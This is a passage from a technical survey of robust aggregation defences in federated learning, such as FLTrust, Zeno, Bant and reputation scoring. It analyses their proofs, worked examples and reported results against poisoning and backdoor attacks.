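On heterogeneous MNIST, FLTrust withstood the older attacks with up to 90% of the nodes hostile. Krum failed against the attack designed for it when 10% were hostile. Cao and colleagues report that under the adaptive attack, the maximum share of hostile nodes FLTrust could withstand was between 40% and 60%, depending on the dataset.

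The adaptive attack was fairly weak, though, because it explored very few of the updates an attacker could send. It made 100 random probes for each hostile update, while the image networks in these tests have over 100,000 parameters. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that stronger attacks might exist, and later researchers built some.

### The convergence theorem

Cao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which they state for an arbitrary number of hostile nodes. It assumes that:

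- the expected loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl, with curvature at least $\mu$ everywhere) and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$;
- the gradient noise has limited tails;
- each node makes one local step per round;
- the root dataset and every node's data are independent samples from one distribution.

If $w^*$ is the best model and $w^t$ the model after $t$ rounds, then with high probability

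$$\lVert w^t - w^*\rVert \le (1-\rho)^t\,\lVert w^0 - w^*\rVert + \frac{12\alpha\Delta_1}{\rho}$$

$$\rho = 1 - \left(\sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\alpha\Delta_2 + 2\alpha L\right)$$

Here $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ measure the noise in $g_0$. They shrink as the root dataset grows, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$ for a model with $d$ parameters. With 100,000 parameters and 100 root examples, this square root is above 30.

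The assumptions exclude most cases of interest, because neural network losses are not convex and heterogeneous data violates the last condition. A more basic problem is that the bound never shrinks. The proof sets the learning rate to $\alpha = \mu/(2L^2)$, which makes the last term in the bracket equal to $\mu/L$. Even if the root data is perfect and $\Delta_2 = 0$, the bracket is $\sqrt{1-x^2/4}+x$ with $x=\mu/L$, which is greater than 1 for every $x$ between 0 and 1. For $x=0.5$ it is 1.47, so $\rho$ is $-0.47$ and the first term of the bound grows by 47% per round.

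The proof allows the aggregate to differ from the true gradient by twice the gradient's length. That is enough to reverse the step, and no positive learning rate $\alpha$ can correct it.

A better proof could not establish convergence for an arbitrary number of hostile nodes either, so the case for FLTrust has to rest on experiments. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance from $w^*$, so that an ideal $g_0$ points straight at $w^*$ and its length equals the remaining distance. Suppose also that every node is hostile and sends the same vector at just under 90 degrees to $g_0$, which gives it a score of 0.01. The server divides by the total of the scores, so the low scores do not shrink the combined update. With the proof's learning rate of 0.5, the model moves sideways and ends each round about 11% further from $w^*$.

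### Why a little verified data can help so much

A set of 100 examples can protect a model from a hostile majority even though it is too small to train a decent model. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies a simpler version of this problem, in which a learner has a large dataset where only a fraction $p$ of the points are real, plus a few verified points. The paper calls this the semi-verified model.

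If $p$ is one half, an attacker can add a shifted copy of the real data, and the learner can't tell which copy is real, just as a server can't tell which nodes to trust when half of them are hostile. But the number of copies is limited because each needs about as many points as the real group. If a quarter of the data is real, only about four groups can be large enough to be the real one. The learner can therefore produce a short list of candidate answers, one of which is close to the truth (list-decodable learning), and use the verified points to choose among them. Choosing among $m$ candidates takes on the order of $\log m$ verified points, far fewer than learning the answer from scratch.

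In federated learning the points would be the updates. Suppose that 25 of 100 nodes are honest and their updates scatter around $(1,2)$. The 75 hostile nodes form three equally large groups around $(-5,-10)$, $(10,0)$ and $(0,-8)$. The root dataset is so small that its reference update is $(2,1)$, a poor estimate of $(1,2)$. The honest group is still by far the closest of the four to the reference update, so the server can use the average of 25 honest updates instead of its own poor estimate. The root dataset only has to be good enough to choose the right group. An attacker could place a group close enough to the honest one to be mistaken for it, but a group that close does less harm.

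FLTrust doesn't work this way, because it scores each update separately. In this example it gives the honest updates a score of 0.80, the group at $(10,0)$ 0.89, and the other two groups zero. The aggregate is about $(1.65, 0.94)$, much closer to the faulty reference than to the honest updates. So the theory shows that, at least in simple settings, a small root dataset contains enough information to overcome a hostile majority, but it gives no guarantee for FLTrust.

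The guarantees are also far from practical at the scale of federated learning. For estimating a mean, Charikar and colleagues obtain a list of about $1/p$ candidates, the best of which has an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\log(2/p)/p}$, where $\sigma$ bounds the spread of the real data in any direction. This requires at least $d/p$ points, so a model with $d = 100{,}000$ parameters and a fraction $p = 1/4$ of honest nodes would need 400,000 updates in a round. They show that a single verified point is enough to pick a good answer for some problems, but their bound for ordinary linear classification is nearly vacuous.

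Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, removed one of the limits. With every earlier efficient method, even the best candidate on the list was some distance from the truth, and verified points could not reduce that error. They showed that a longer list can contain a candidate within any chosen error $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Finding it takes on the order of $\log^2(1/p)/\varepsilon^4$ verified points, regardless of the number of parameters $d$. But the result covers only Gaussian data with the same known spread in every direction, and the amount of unverified data required grows too fast with $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ for the method to work on any neural network.

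### What the root dataset has to be

In tests on heterogeneous MNIST, Cao and colleagues varied the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples and found that 100 was enough, with only slight gains beyond that. They expect a company to have its employees produce or label the examples by hand, which is easy for digits or typed text but would be harder for rare diseases. Some later schemes use more data. In *When Does Trust Help?* (2026), on detecting network intrusions, the server holds at least 1,024 examples that no node has. It also mixes the reference update into the aggregate, which hurt FLTrust when the root dataset had only 100 examples.

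The mix of examples matters more than their number. Cao and colleagues skewed the root dataset by taking a growing share of it from a single class. At 60%, one class had 60 of the 100 examples and each of the other nine had about four. The error rates on CIFAR-10 were:

| Share of root examples from one class | 10% (no skew) | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18% | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
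| Krum attack | 18% | 18% | 19% | 33% | 90% | 90% |
| Adaptive attack | 20% | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |

A moderate skew does little harm. At a skew of 60%, the model is still usable if nobody attacks it, but the adaptive attack raises the error from 21% to 68%. At 80%, the model is no better than guessing even when every node is honest. The skew at which the model fails varies by dataset. Under the adaptive attack, error on heterogeneous MNIST was 13% at a skew of 60% and 90% at 80%, while error on Fashion-MNIST was already 90% at 60%.

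In an experiment, researchers can sample the root dataset from the same pool as the nodes' data. A real operator uses federated learning because it cannot access that pool, so it cannot directly check how skewed its root dataset is.

Even with a balanced root dataset, an honest node will look untrustworthy if its data differs enough from that dataset. *FoggyTrust* (2026) points out this problem and proposes a hierarchy of trust that uses similarities among local groups of nodes. *FL-OA* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the large number of parameters and computes the cosine only over those it identifies as critical.

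The reference update $g_0$ also caps the length of the aggregate. If the model fits the root examples perfectly, $g_0$ shrinks towards zero and training stalls, even if the nodes still have much to contribute. This evidently did not happen early enough to matter in the original experiments. A related problem arises late in training, when honest updates are mostly noise. *Secure-CHG* shows that the cosine between an honest update and the average update is then negative about half the time, and that an attacker who imitates the noise gets the same distribution of scores. The same reasoning applies to $g_0$ once it is also mostly noise.

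Finally, the root dataset must be clean, because corrupting its 100 examples does more damage than corrupting a majority of the nodes. Cao and colleagues accept that FLTrust may fail if an insider tampers with the dataset or if the server gathers it from the internet. In the four-node example, suppose tampering reverses the reference to $(-3,-4)$. The attacker's update now scores 1, the other three score 0, and the server applies $(-3,-4)$.

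### FLTG and skewed root data

Wen, Ai and colleagues (2025), in *FLTG*, tried to make the method less dependent on a representative root dataset. Their server uses $g_0$ only to exclude updates with a cosine of zero or less and to set the length of the rest. The weights come from elsewhere:

1. Among the remaining updates, the server finds the one least aligned with the previous round's global update. Call it $g_{ref}$.
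2. Each remaining update gets the weight $1 - \cos(g_i, g_{ref})$, so updates that resemble $g_{ref}$ count for less.
3. The server rescales the updates to the length of $g_0$ and takes the weighted average. (In the first round, which has no predecessor, it uses FLTrust's scores.)

In the four-node example, suppose that the previous global update $g_0$ pointed along $(3,4)$. The update $(-30,-40)$ is dropped, and $(5,0)$ becomes $g_{ref}$, with weight 0. The update $(6,8)$ gets weight 0.4 and $(0,50)$ gets 1, so the aggregate is about $(0.86, 4.71)$. The update that points exactly along $g_0$ has less than half the weight of one that is 37 degrees off. This makes sense if the node that supplied $g_{ref}$ is hostile, but if it is an honest node with rare data, it loses all its influence and the nodes most unlike it gain influence.

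FLTG's reported results on skewed root data are nevertheless much better than FLTrust's. On MNIST with all root examples from one class and no attack, accuracy was 92% with FLTG and 35% with FLTrust. With 60% of root examples from one class and an adaptive attack, accuracy was 94% with FLTG and 10% with FLTrust. Both methods failed under attack when all root examples came from one class, with accuracy of at most 13%.

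These figures need some caution because the two papers' results for FLTrust itself differ. On evenly distributed MNIST with 60% of the root examples from one class, Cao and colleagues reported 12% error under the adaptive attack and 89% under the Krum attack, while Wen and colleagues reported 90% and 9%. The point at which FLTrust fails apparently depends on implementation details or the random sample, so a comparison at a single level of skew proves little. For their comparison with Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, Wen and colleagues rescaled Cao and colleagues' published figures rather than rerunning those methods.

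### A test on fine-tuning

Many developers now train a model centrally first and use federated learning only to adapt it. They can easily get a root dataset by keeping some of the data from the first stage. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested FLTrust in this setting in *Federated Art Chase*. They trained a small image network to recognise ten kinds of sketch, then had ten nodes adapt its 12,810-parameter last layer for 50 rounds. The server kept 1,000 images from the central training, 100 per class, as the root dataset.

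Hostile nodes planted a backdoor by adding a small white pattern to 20% of their training images and relabelling those images as donuts. They otherwise trained as instructed. The scores are averages over all rounds:

| Hostile nodes | Honest score | Hostile score | Hostile share of weight, averaging | Hostile share of weight, FLTrust | Backdoor success, averaging | Backdoor success, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
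| 1 of 10 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 9.8% | 5.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 34.3% | 18.2% | 21.9% | 1.8% |
| 5 of 10 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 50.1% | 26.6% | 31.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 of 10 | – | 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 54.7% | 50.2% |

With three or five hostile nodes, FLTrust cut the backdoor's success by a factor of about eight to twelve. It did not measurably reduce accuracy on ordinary images when some nodes were honest, and it added 6.4% to the running time. But it never rejected a node, because every node had a positive score in every round, both in this attack and in one that relabelled circles as donuts. Scores averaged 0.38 to 0.43 for honest nodes and 0.16 to 0.29 for hostile ones. If every score had been zero, the formula would have divided by zero, so Perifanis and Pavlidis had the server apply $g_0$ alone in that case, but it never arose.

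The hostile scores were positive because most of the hostile nodes' data was clean. In a space of 12,810 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about 0.01, so a score of 0.2 means substantial agreement with $g_0$. FLTrust gives each update a single score, so it adds the poisoned part to the model along with the useful part. With five hostile nodes, the backdoor's success rate was still rising at the end, from 3.0% in round 40 to 4.0% in round 50, so FLTrust may have slowed the attack rather than stopped it.

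Lower weights explain only part of the protection. With three hostile nodes, FLTrust roughly halved their share of the weight, yet the backdoor's success fell to a twelfth. Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute much of the difference to rescaling, which prevents a hostile update from being longer than $g_0$.

In the label-flipping runs, the score followed the amount of poisoned data in an update rather than the sender's intentions. Three hostile nodes that happened to hold 64% of all the circles got an average score of 0.23, and FLTrust reduced their attack's success rate from 12.6% to 0.8%. Five hostile nodes with 21% of the circles scored higher, at 0.29, and had no effect even under plain averaging.

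Perifanis and Pavlidis ran each configuration once. The attackers did not try to raise their scores, and the root images came from the same distribution as the test images, which favours the defence. Even under those conditions, FLTrust gave almost no protection when all ten nodes were hostile. Every update was poisoned, and the server weights updates by their relative scores, so scoring them all low did not reduce their combined weight.

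## Scoring an update by its effect on loss

A server with a root dataset can also judge an update by trying it out. It adds the update to a copy of the model, measures the loss on the root dataset before and after, and trusts the update if the loss falls. This is closer to what the server cares about than an angle is. (Gauntlet, a system for training language models with open participation, uses such a test under the name LossScore.)

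### Zeno

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, turned this test into a score. Write $\ell_0(w)$ for the average loss of model $w$ on a sample that the server draws. Then

$$s_i = \ell_0(w) - \ell_0(w + \alpha g_i) - \rho\lVert g_i\rVert^2$$

The first two terms give the fall in loss after a step along the update. The last term, with a small constant $\rho$, penalises long updates, because a bad update does little harm if it is short. The server draws a new sample after the updates have arrived, so hostile nodes cannot tailor their updates to it. It then discards the $b$ lowest-scoring updates and averages the rest. The number $b$ must be at least the number of hostile nodes.

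Take the four updates from the FLTrust example. Suppose the model is at $(0,0)$ and the loss is half the squared distance from $(3,4)$, so it starts at 12.5 and the reference update is again $(3,4)$. With $\rho = 0.001$ the results are:

| Update | Cosine with $g_0$ | Fall in loss, $\alpha=0.1$ | Zeno score, $\alpha=0.1$ | Fall in loss, $\alpha=1$ | Zeno score, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
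| (6, 8) | 1 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| (5, 0) | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.35 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (−30, −40) | −1 | −37.5 | −40 | −1,500 | −1,502.5 |
| (0, 50) | 0.8 | 7.5 | 5 | −1,050 | −1,052.5 |

With $\alpha=0.1$ and $b=1$, the server drops the reversed update and the loss falls to 5.6. With $\alpha=1$, it drops the same update, but $(0,50)$ is now nearly as harmful, and the loss rises to about 118. Setting $b=2$ would have reduced the loss to 3.1. Because the server ranks updates without requiring a minimum score, it keeps a harmful update whenever $b$ is too small.

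Xie and colleagues tested Zeno on CIFAR-10 with up to 12 of 20 nodes faulty, scoring each update on four images. When the 12 faulty nodes all sent copies of one reversed update, training diverged under averaging, the median and Krum, but not under Zeno. However, the faults were simple, and the server's samples came from the same distribution as the nodes' data. Even in the test with heterogeneous data, the server had access to the whole dataset. Such access is plausible when a coordinator hands out data to volunteers' computers, but not in federated learning.

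Xie and colleagues also argued that a single example is enough in theory, because the noise in the sample does not appear in their convergence bound. In *Bant*, Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026) found an error in the proof of that bound. The proof treats the sample as an unbiased measure of the result, even though the server has already used the same sample to select updates. An update that happens to suit the sample is more likely to be selected, and its score on that sample then overstates its quality.

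### Zeno++ and asynchronous training

In asynchronous training the server applies each update as soon as it arrives, so it has no batch of updates to rank. *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) uses a fixed threshold instead. To avoid measuring the loss for every arrival, it also replaces the fall in loss with a first-order approximation:

$$\ell_0(w) - \ell_0(w+\alpha g_i) \approx \alpha\langle g_0, g_i\rangle$$

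Here $g_0$ is the negative gradient of $\ell_0$. The server applies the update if $\alpha\langle g_0,g_i\rangle - \rho\lVert g_i\rVert^2 \ge -\alpha\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance.

The approximation treats the loss surface as a flat slope, which works only for short steps. With $\alpha=0.1$ it gives 5 for $(6,8)$, close to the true 4.5, but 20 for $(0,50)$, where the true fall is 7.5. Zeno++ limits this problem by first rescaling every update to the length of $g_0$. But once all updates have that length, the condition reduces to

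$$\cos(g_i, g_0) \ge \frac{\rho}{\alpha} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert g_0\rVert^2}$$

so Zeno++ is really a test of direction, much like FLTrust with a yes or no in place of a weight. With the published settings ($\alpha=0.1$, $\rho=0.002$, $\varepsilon=0.1$) and a reference update of length 5, the cosine must be at least 0.016. Once $g_0$ is shorter than about 0.31, the server accepts everything, even exact reversals, though the rescaling keeps them equally short.

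The server recomputes $g_0$ in the background, after every ten updates in the experiments. Xie and colleagues gave the server 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and had 8 of 10 nodes reverse their updates and multiply them by ten. The model still made reasonable progress and did much better than one trained on the server's images alone, but Zeno++ rejected about half of the honest updates.

### Comparing the aggregate with and without an update

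Zeno tests each update alone, although the server will apply a combination of updates. Fang and colleagues proposed two rules that test an update's effect on the combination. For each node, the server runs its aggregation rule once with the node's update and once without it, and evaluates both resulting models on a small validation set. Error-rate-based rejection (ERR) removes the $c$ updates that raise the error rate most, where $c$ is the assumed maximum number of hostile nodes. Loss-function-based rejection (LFR) removes the $c$ updates that raise the loss most. The server then aggregates the remaining updates.

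They tried both rules against their own attacks, on MNIST with 20 of 100 nodes hostile and 100 validation images. These are the error rates of the final model:

| Aggregation rule and attack | No attack | Attack, no rejection | ERR | LFR | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, Krum attack | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean, trimmed-mean attack | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median, trimmed-mean attack | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |
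| Trimmed mean, Krum attack | 12% | 15% | 17% | 18% | 18% |

LFR completely undid the trimmed-mean attack. ERR did much worse, probably because an error rate on 100 images can only change in steps of one percentage point. Removing one of a hundred updates will often change no predictions, so many nodes get the same score.

The poor result for Krum probably has a different cause. In that attack, the hostile nodes send near-copies of one update. If the server leaves out the copy that Krum selected, Krum can pick another and the aggregate hardly changes, so each copy looks harmless. Testing each update on its own, as Zeno does, avoids this problem.

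### Bant

Bant, the method of Molodtsov and colleagues, does not need to know the number of hostile nodes. It turns the fall in loss into a weight and carries the weight from round to round, so its trust score is partly a reputation. The trial function is the average loss on $N$ examples held by the server, again written $\ell_0$ here. In each round the server takes four steps:

1. It computes $\theta_i = \ell_0(w) - \ell_0(w+\alpha g_i)$ for each update and replaces negative values with zero.
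2. It divides each $\theta_i$ by their total to get the node's share. If no update lowers the loss, every node gets a share of $1/n$.
3. It sets the node's trust score to $(1-\beta)$ times the old score plus $\beta$ times the share. Scores start at $1/n$, and the experiments used $\beta=0.5$.
4. It adds up the updates weighted by these scores, leaving out any that failed to lower the loss in this round, and moves the model.

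In the four-node example with $\alpha=0.1$, the shares are 34%, 10%, 0% and 56%, and the new scores are 0.29, 0.18, 0.125 and 0.41. The reversed update has no effect, but its sender keeps half its initial score.

The memory helps honest nodes, whose updates sometimes raise the trial loss by chance. Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge that it also helps attackers, so the fourth step excludes harmful updates whatever their sender's score. But that step checks only whether the loss fell, and a node with a high score keeps at least half of that score for an update that barely lowers the loss.

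The server does not rescale the remaining scores to sum to 1, so rejecting updates shortens the step, unlike in FLTrust. If every update raises the loss, the model does not change.

#### The convergence claim

The theorem for Bant covers a hostile majority. It assumes that:

- the trial loss is convex, and its gradient changes at a rate of at most $L$;
- honest nodes send unbiased estimates of their own gradients, with variance at most $\sigma^2$;
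- honest nodes have similar data, in the sense that $\lVert\nabla F_i(w)-\nabla F(w)\rVert^2 \le \delta_1+\delta_2\lVert\nabla F(w)\rVert^2$ with $\delta_2\le 1/12$, where $F_i$ is the loss at node $i$ and $F$ the average over all nodes;
- at least one node is honest in every round, while the hostile ones may know everything the others compute;
- the learning rate $\alpha$ is at most $1/(13L)$.

If $G$ is the smallest number of honest nodes in any round, then after $T$ rounds

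$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla F(w^t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{4n}{\beta G}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell_0(w^0)-\ell_0^*]}{\alpha T} + 6L\alpha\sigma^2 + 3\delta_1 + 4\zeta(N)$$

where $\ell_0^*$ is the lowest possible trial loss. The left side is the average squared gradient, which is small when training has nearly settled. The first term on the right vanishes with time, but slowly if few nodes are honest. With one honest node in 100, it takes a hundred times as many rounds to reach a given size as it would with all 100 honest. A smaller learning rate shrinks the second term.

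The last two terms never vanish. The error $\zeta(N)$ comes from the limited trial sample and falls roughly as $1/N$. The term $3\delta_1$ reflects differences between the nodes' data, which can be large in federated learning. Molodtsov and colleagues criticise earlier methods for requiring the server to hold a representative sample of everyone's data. Their similarity condition also applies to the server's own data, so it relaxes that requirement without removing it.

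Convexity matters because Bant tests each update separately but applies a weighted sum of them. On a convex loss, an average of several improvements is also an improvement. On the loss of a neural network, two updates may lead toward different minima, and their average may land between them, where the loss is higher. The variant AutoBant searches directly for the set of weights that gives the lowest trial loss. Its theorem drops both the convexity assumption and the factor $n/(\beta G)$, but assumes that the search finds the best weights.

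#### The experiments

The earlier and longer version of the paper, *Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025), gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 for ten nodes with 5,000 images each and a trial set of 500. The first column uses Adam, a common training method, with no defence:

| Attack and hostile nodes | No defence | FLTrust | Zeno | Bant | AutoBant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 77% | 91% | 86% | 91% |
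| Flipped labels, 5 of 10 | 21% | 69% | 16% | 86% | 88% |
| Reversed updates, 6 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 41% | 85% | 78% |
| Random updates, 5 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 85% | 90% |
| Small shift that mimics the majority, 4 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 86% | 88% |
| Minus half the honest average, 5 of 10 | 83% | 52% | 10% | 75% | 85% |
| Minus half the honest average, 7 of 10 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 73% | 67% |

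Bant and AutoBant kept the model usable under every attack. But Bant lost four points when nobody attacked, and it did worse than no defence in the sixth row, where the honest half already outweighs the hostile half.

The comparison with the older methods is less convincing. Zeno discarded only three updates per round, but every attack had more than three hostile nodes. With 4 of 10 nodes reversing their updates, FLTrust reached 25% accuracy, compared with 62% for no defence. This is strange because FLTrust's formula is supposed to give reversed updates no weight, so some part of the set-up was evidently unsuitable for it.

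A second experiment tested the detection of atrial fibrillation in heart recordings from five hospitals, with 100 recordings from a separate public dataset as the trial set. It measured performance by the G-mean, the square root of sensitivity times specificity. Under four attacks, with two to four of the five hospitals hostile, Bant scored between 0.946 and 0.956, while training without a defence fell from 0.956 to between 0.125 and 0.348. Zeno scored at most 0.163 when it discarded two updates, but between 0.945 and 0.954 when it discarded three. Bant's advantage over a well-tuned Zeno was therefore mainly that nobody had to guess how many updates to discard.

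Bant also worked with only 100 trial images on CIFAR-10, whereas AutoBant failed to converge with so few. AutoBant did better on strongly heterogeneous data, where its accuracy rose smoothly to between 85% and 88% while Bant's swung widely from round to round.

### Loss and direction compared

**Computing time.** A server that scores updates by loss has to run the model on its sample once for every update, whereas one that compares directions trains once on the root dataset and then computes one cosine per update. In CIFAR-10 tests with ten nodes, a round took 18 seconds without a defence, 29 with Bant and 38 with Zeno, which both compare losses, and 58 with FLTrust, which compares directions. With 1,000 nodes and 500 trial images, scoring by loss would mean running the model on an image about 500,000 times per round, while FLTrust's single training run would take no longer than before.

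Measuring the loss before and after an update on the same examples removes much of the noise, since examples that are hard before the update are mostly still hard after it. *VARS-FL* (2026), which ranks nodes by the difference between these losses, found that switching to a validation set with equal numbers of examples from each class changed the final loss by only 0.005. The validation set still has to be large enough to measure small changes reliably. Suppose an update lowers the average loss by 0.01, and the change on individual examples has a standard deviation of 0.1. With 100 examples, the measured change has the wrong sign about 16% of the time, and with 1,000 examples, less than 0.1%.

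More examples do not help when honest updates actually make the model worse on the server's data, which often happens when nodes are heterogeneous. In an image experiment in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), 28 of 100 participants submitted at least one model with only 10% accuracy.

*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (Shrestha and Joshi, 2026) therefore compares each update's effect on accuracy with the median effect in the round. The server rejects an update if its effect is more than 3.5 robust standard deviations below the median, or if it fails a separate check on direction and length. In a test on MNIST with 20% of 50 nodes flipping labels, the method rejected 96% of hostile updates and kept 90% of honest ones when the data was moderately heterogeneous, but 89% and 77% when it was severely heterogeneous. However, the median is a sound standard only if most of the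 round's updates are honest, an assumption that Zeno and Bant avoid.

**Step size.** Unlike a cosine, a loss test detects overlong updates without a separate length check, but its result holds only for the step size the server tried. In the worked example, $(0,50)$ has the best score of the four updates with $\alpha=0.1$ and a very poor one with $\alpha=1$. Even $(6,8)$, which points in exactly the right direction, overshoots with $\alpha=1$ and doesn't reduce the loss.

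### Errors that average loss cannot detect

Suppose the model in the worked example has a third parameter that affects only pictures with a small white mark, and the root dataset contains no such pictures. An honest node sends $(6,8,0)$. An attacker sends $(6,8,10)$, which improves the model just as much on ordinary pictures but causes errors on marked ones. With $\alpha=0.1$, both updates lower the loss by 4.5. Zeno scores them 4.4 and 4.3, which differ only because of the length penalty, and Bant gives them equal shares. Adding more unmarked pictures to the root dataset would not help distinguish the updates, because the loss depends only on the model's outputs for the test examples.

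Attackers can produce such updates easily. *BaFFLe* (2020) describes the standard method, in which the attacker trains on a mixture of poisoned and correctly labelled data so that the model learns the planted error as a side task and stays good at the main one. *Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (2022) adds that the attacker includes the loss on clean data in its training objective so that the update passes an accuracy check.

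Scoring by direction works slightly better here. The reference update is $(3,4,0)$, so FLTrust gives the honest update a score of 1 and the attacker's 0.71. The attacker's score is lower because the cosine divides by the update's full length, which includes movement in parameters that the root dataset gives no information about. But a score of 0.71 still lets the planted error into the model.

Even if the root dataset contains a few relevant examples, the attacker can compensate by lowering the loss on the others. For example, if 2 of 500 images show green cars and the planted error raises the loss on each from nearly 0 to 5, those two images raise the average loss by 0.02. The update still passes if it lowers the loss on the other 498 images by slightly more than 0.02 on average.

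The experiments on Zeno, Zeno++, ERR, LFR and Bant, and those of Shrestha and Joshi, all used untargeted attacks, so their good results don't show whether the methods work against planted errors. Fang and colleagues mention tRONI, an earlier defence for ordinary training data that measures an example's effect on the attacker's target alone, but the server would have to know the target. The server could instead check the loss for each class separately. That might expose an update that makes the model label dogs as cats, but an error confined to green cars could still go unnoticed because the model classifies other cars correctly.

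## Scoring a node by its record over many rounds

A test on a single round often gives only weak evidence about a node. Suppose a test flags a hostile node in 40% of rounds and an honest one in 20%. Over 100 rounds, the hostile node collects about 40 flags and the honest one about 20. If the results are independent from round to round, about 97% of hostile nodes and fewer than 1% of honest ones will exceed a limit of 30 flags.

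A node's reputation combines evidence from many rounds. It works only if the server can recognise a returning node and the node keeps behaving as it has so far.

### The Beta reputation

Suppose a node behaves well in any round with a fixed but unknown probability $p$, and the server at first considers every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $r$ good rounds and $s$ bad ones, Bayes' rule makes each value of $p$ plausible in proportion to $p^r(1-p)^s$. This is a Beta distribution with parameters $r+1$ and $s+1$, and its mean is the node's reputation:

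$$t = \frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

Here $t_i$ denotes the reputation of node $i$, because $r$ and $s$ conventionally denote counts. A new node starts with a reputation of 0.5, and one good round raises it to 0.67.

Nodes can change, so Gholami and colleagues discount old rounds. Let $I$ be the verdict on the current round, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The server updates the counts by

$$r \leftarrow \rho_1 r + I, \qquad s \leftarrow \rho_2 s + (1-I), \qquad \rho_1 < \rho_2$$

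Because $\rho_1$ is smaller, good rounds fade faster than bad ones. The paper gives no values for the two discounts. With 0.8 for good rounds and 0.95 for bad ones, a node that behaves well for ten rounds and then attacks fares as follows:

| | $r$ | $s$ | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| After ten good rounds | 4.46 | 0 | 0.845 |
| First bad round | 3.57 | 1 | 0.696 |
| Second bad round | 2.86 | 1.95 | 0.567 |
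| Third bad round | 2.29 | 2.85 | 0.460 |
| One good round | 2.83 | 2.71 | 0.508 |

After the third bad round, the node needs 34 good rounds in a row to get back to 0.80.

The discounts also limit how much history counts. With these values, $r$ can never exceed 5 and $s$ can never exceed 20, so even a thousand good rounds raise a node's score only to 0.857. This stops a node from building up unlimited credit, but it also loses much of the benefit of adding up weak evidence. A server needs a long memory to separate 40% from 20%, but a long memory makes it slower to react to a change.

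### Trusted federated averaging

The formula requires each node to be judged good or bad in every round, and Gholami and colleagues offer two ways to do this. In the first, the server computes the average squared distance from each node's model to the other nodes' models, and judges the node good if this average is at most some multiple of the median. For nodes $A$ to $E$ in the Krum example, the attacker's average is about 3.7 times the median, so a multiple of 2 would catch it. This is the familiar comparison within a round, and it still requires an honest majority.

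The second method checks whether the node's latest model is at least as close to the server's previous model as the one the node sent before. If not, the node "has to be malicious" or is sending incorrect messages, according to the paper. That is too strong, since an honest node with unusual data can also move away. A node can also pass the test every time by resending its old model unchanged, because it has then moved no further away.

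The server then uses the reputations as weights, along with the amount of data. The paper calls the result trusted FedAvg:

$$w \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i |D_i|\, t_i\, w_i}{\sum_i |D_i|\, t_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the model that node $i$ sends. The server updates the reputations before it averages, so detecting an attack lowers the node's weight in the same round, but only slightly. Suppose ten nodes with equal data have all behaved well for ten rounds, and one of them starts to attack. Even if the server detects every attack, the attacker's share of the weight falls only from 10% to 8.4% in the first round, then to 6.9% and 5.7% in the next two. Weighting by reputation alone therefore gives little protection against an update many times longer than the others, even in the round in which the server detects it.

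Gholami and colleagues tested a version without a server, in which nodes also use one another's reports. With 80 nodes, 10% of them hostile, the loss settled at 0.18, compared with 0.14 without an attack. The unprotected model did not converge. The hostile nodes sent random parameters drawn from the range of those they had received. The experiment therefore tests reputation against persistent, crude attackers, but not against a node that earns trust before attacking.

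### Nodes that earn trust and then attack

*Secure-CHG* describes such an attacker under the name "Adaptive Strategic Dormancy". The attacker knows the defence and the reputation formula. It trains honestly while the model is improving quickly, builds a high reputation, and turns hostile once training has nearly settled. The Beta formula fails here because its derivation assumes that $p$ is fixed, whereas the honest rounds are evidence about a policy the attacker has since dropped.

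An attacker can also alternate. The table gives approximate long-run reputations for nodes that the server flags in a given share of rounds, first with the discounts above and then with 0.8 for both kinds of round:

| Share of rounds flagged | Discounts 0.8 and 0.95 | 0.8 for both |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| 25% | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 30% | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.50 |

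Making bad rounds fade more slowly lowers the alternating attacker's reputation from 0.64 to 0.39 at 30%. But false alarms also fade more slowly, so an honest node that the server wrongly flags in a quarter of rounds ends up at 0.44, barely above that attacker. The filter in *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* had a similar false alarm rate, rejecting 22% to 26% of honest updates in tests against two backdoor attacks.

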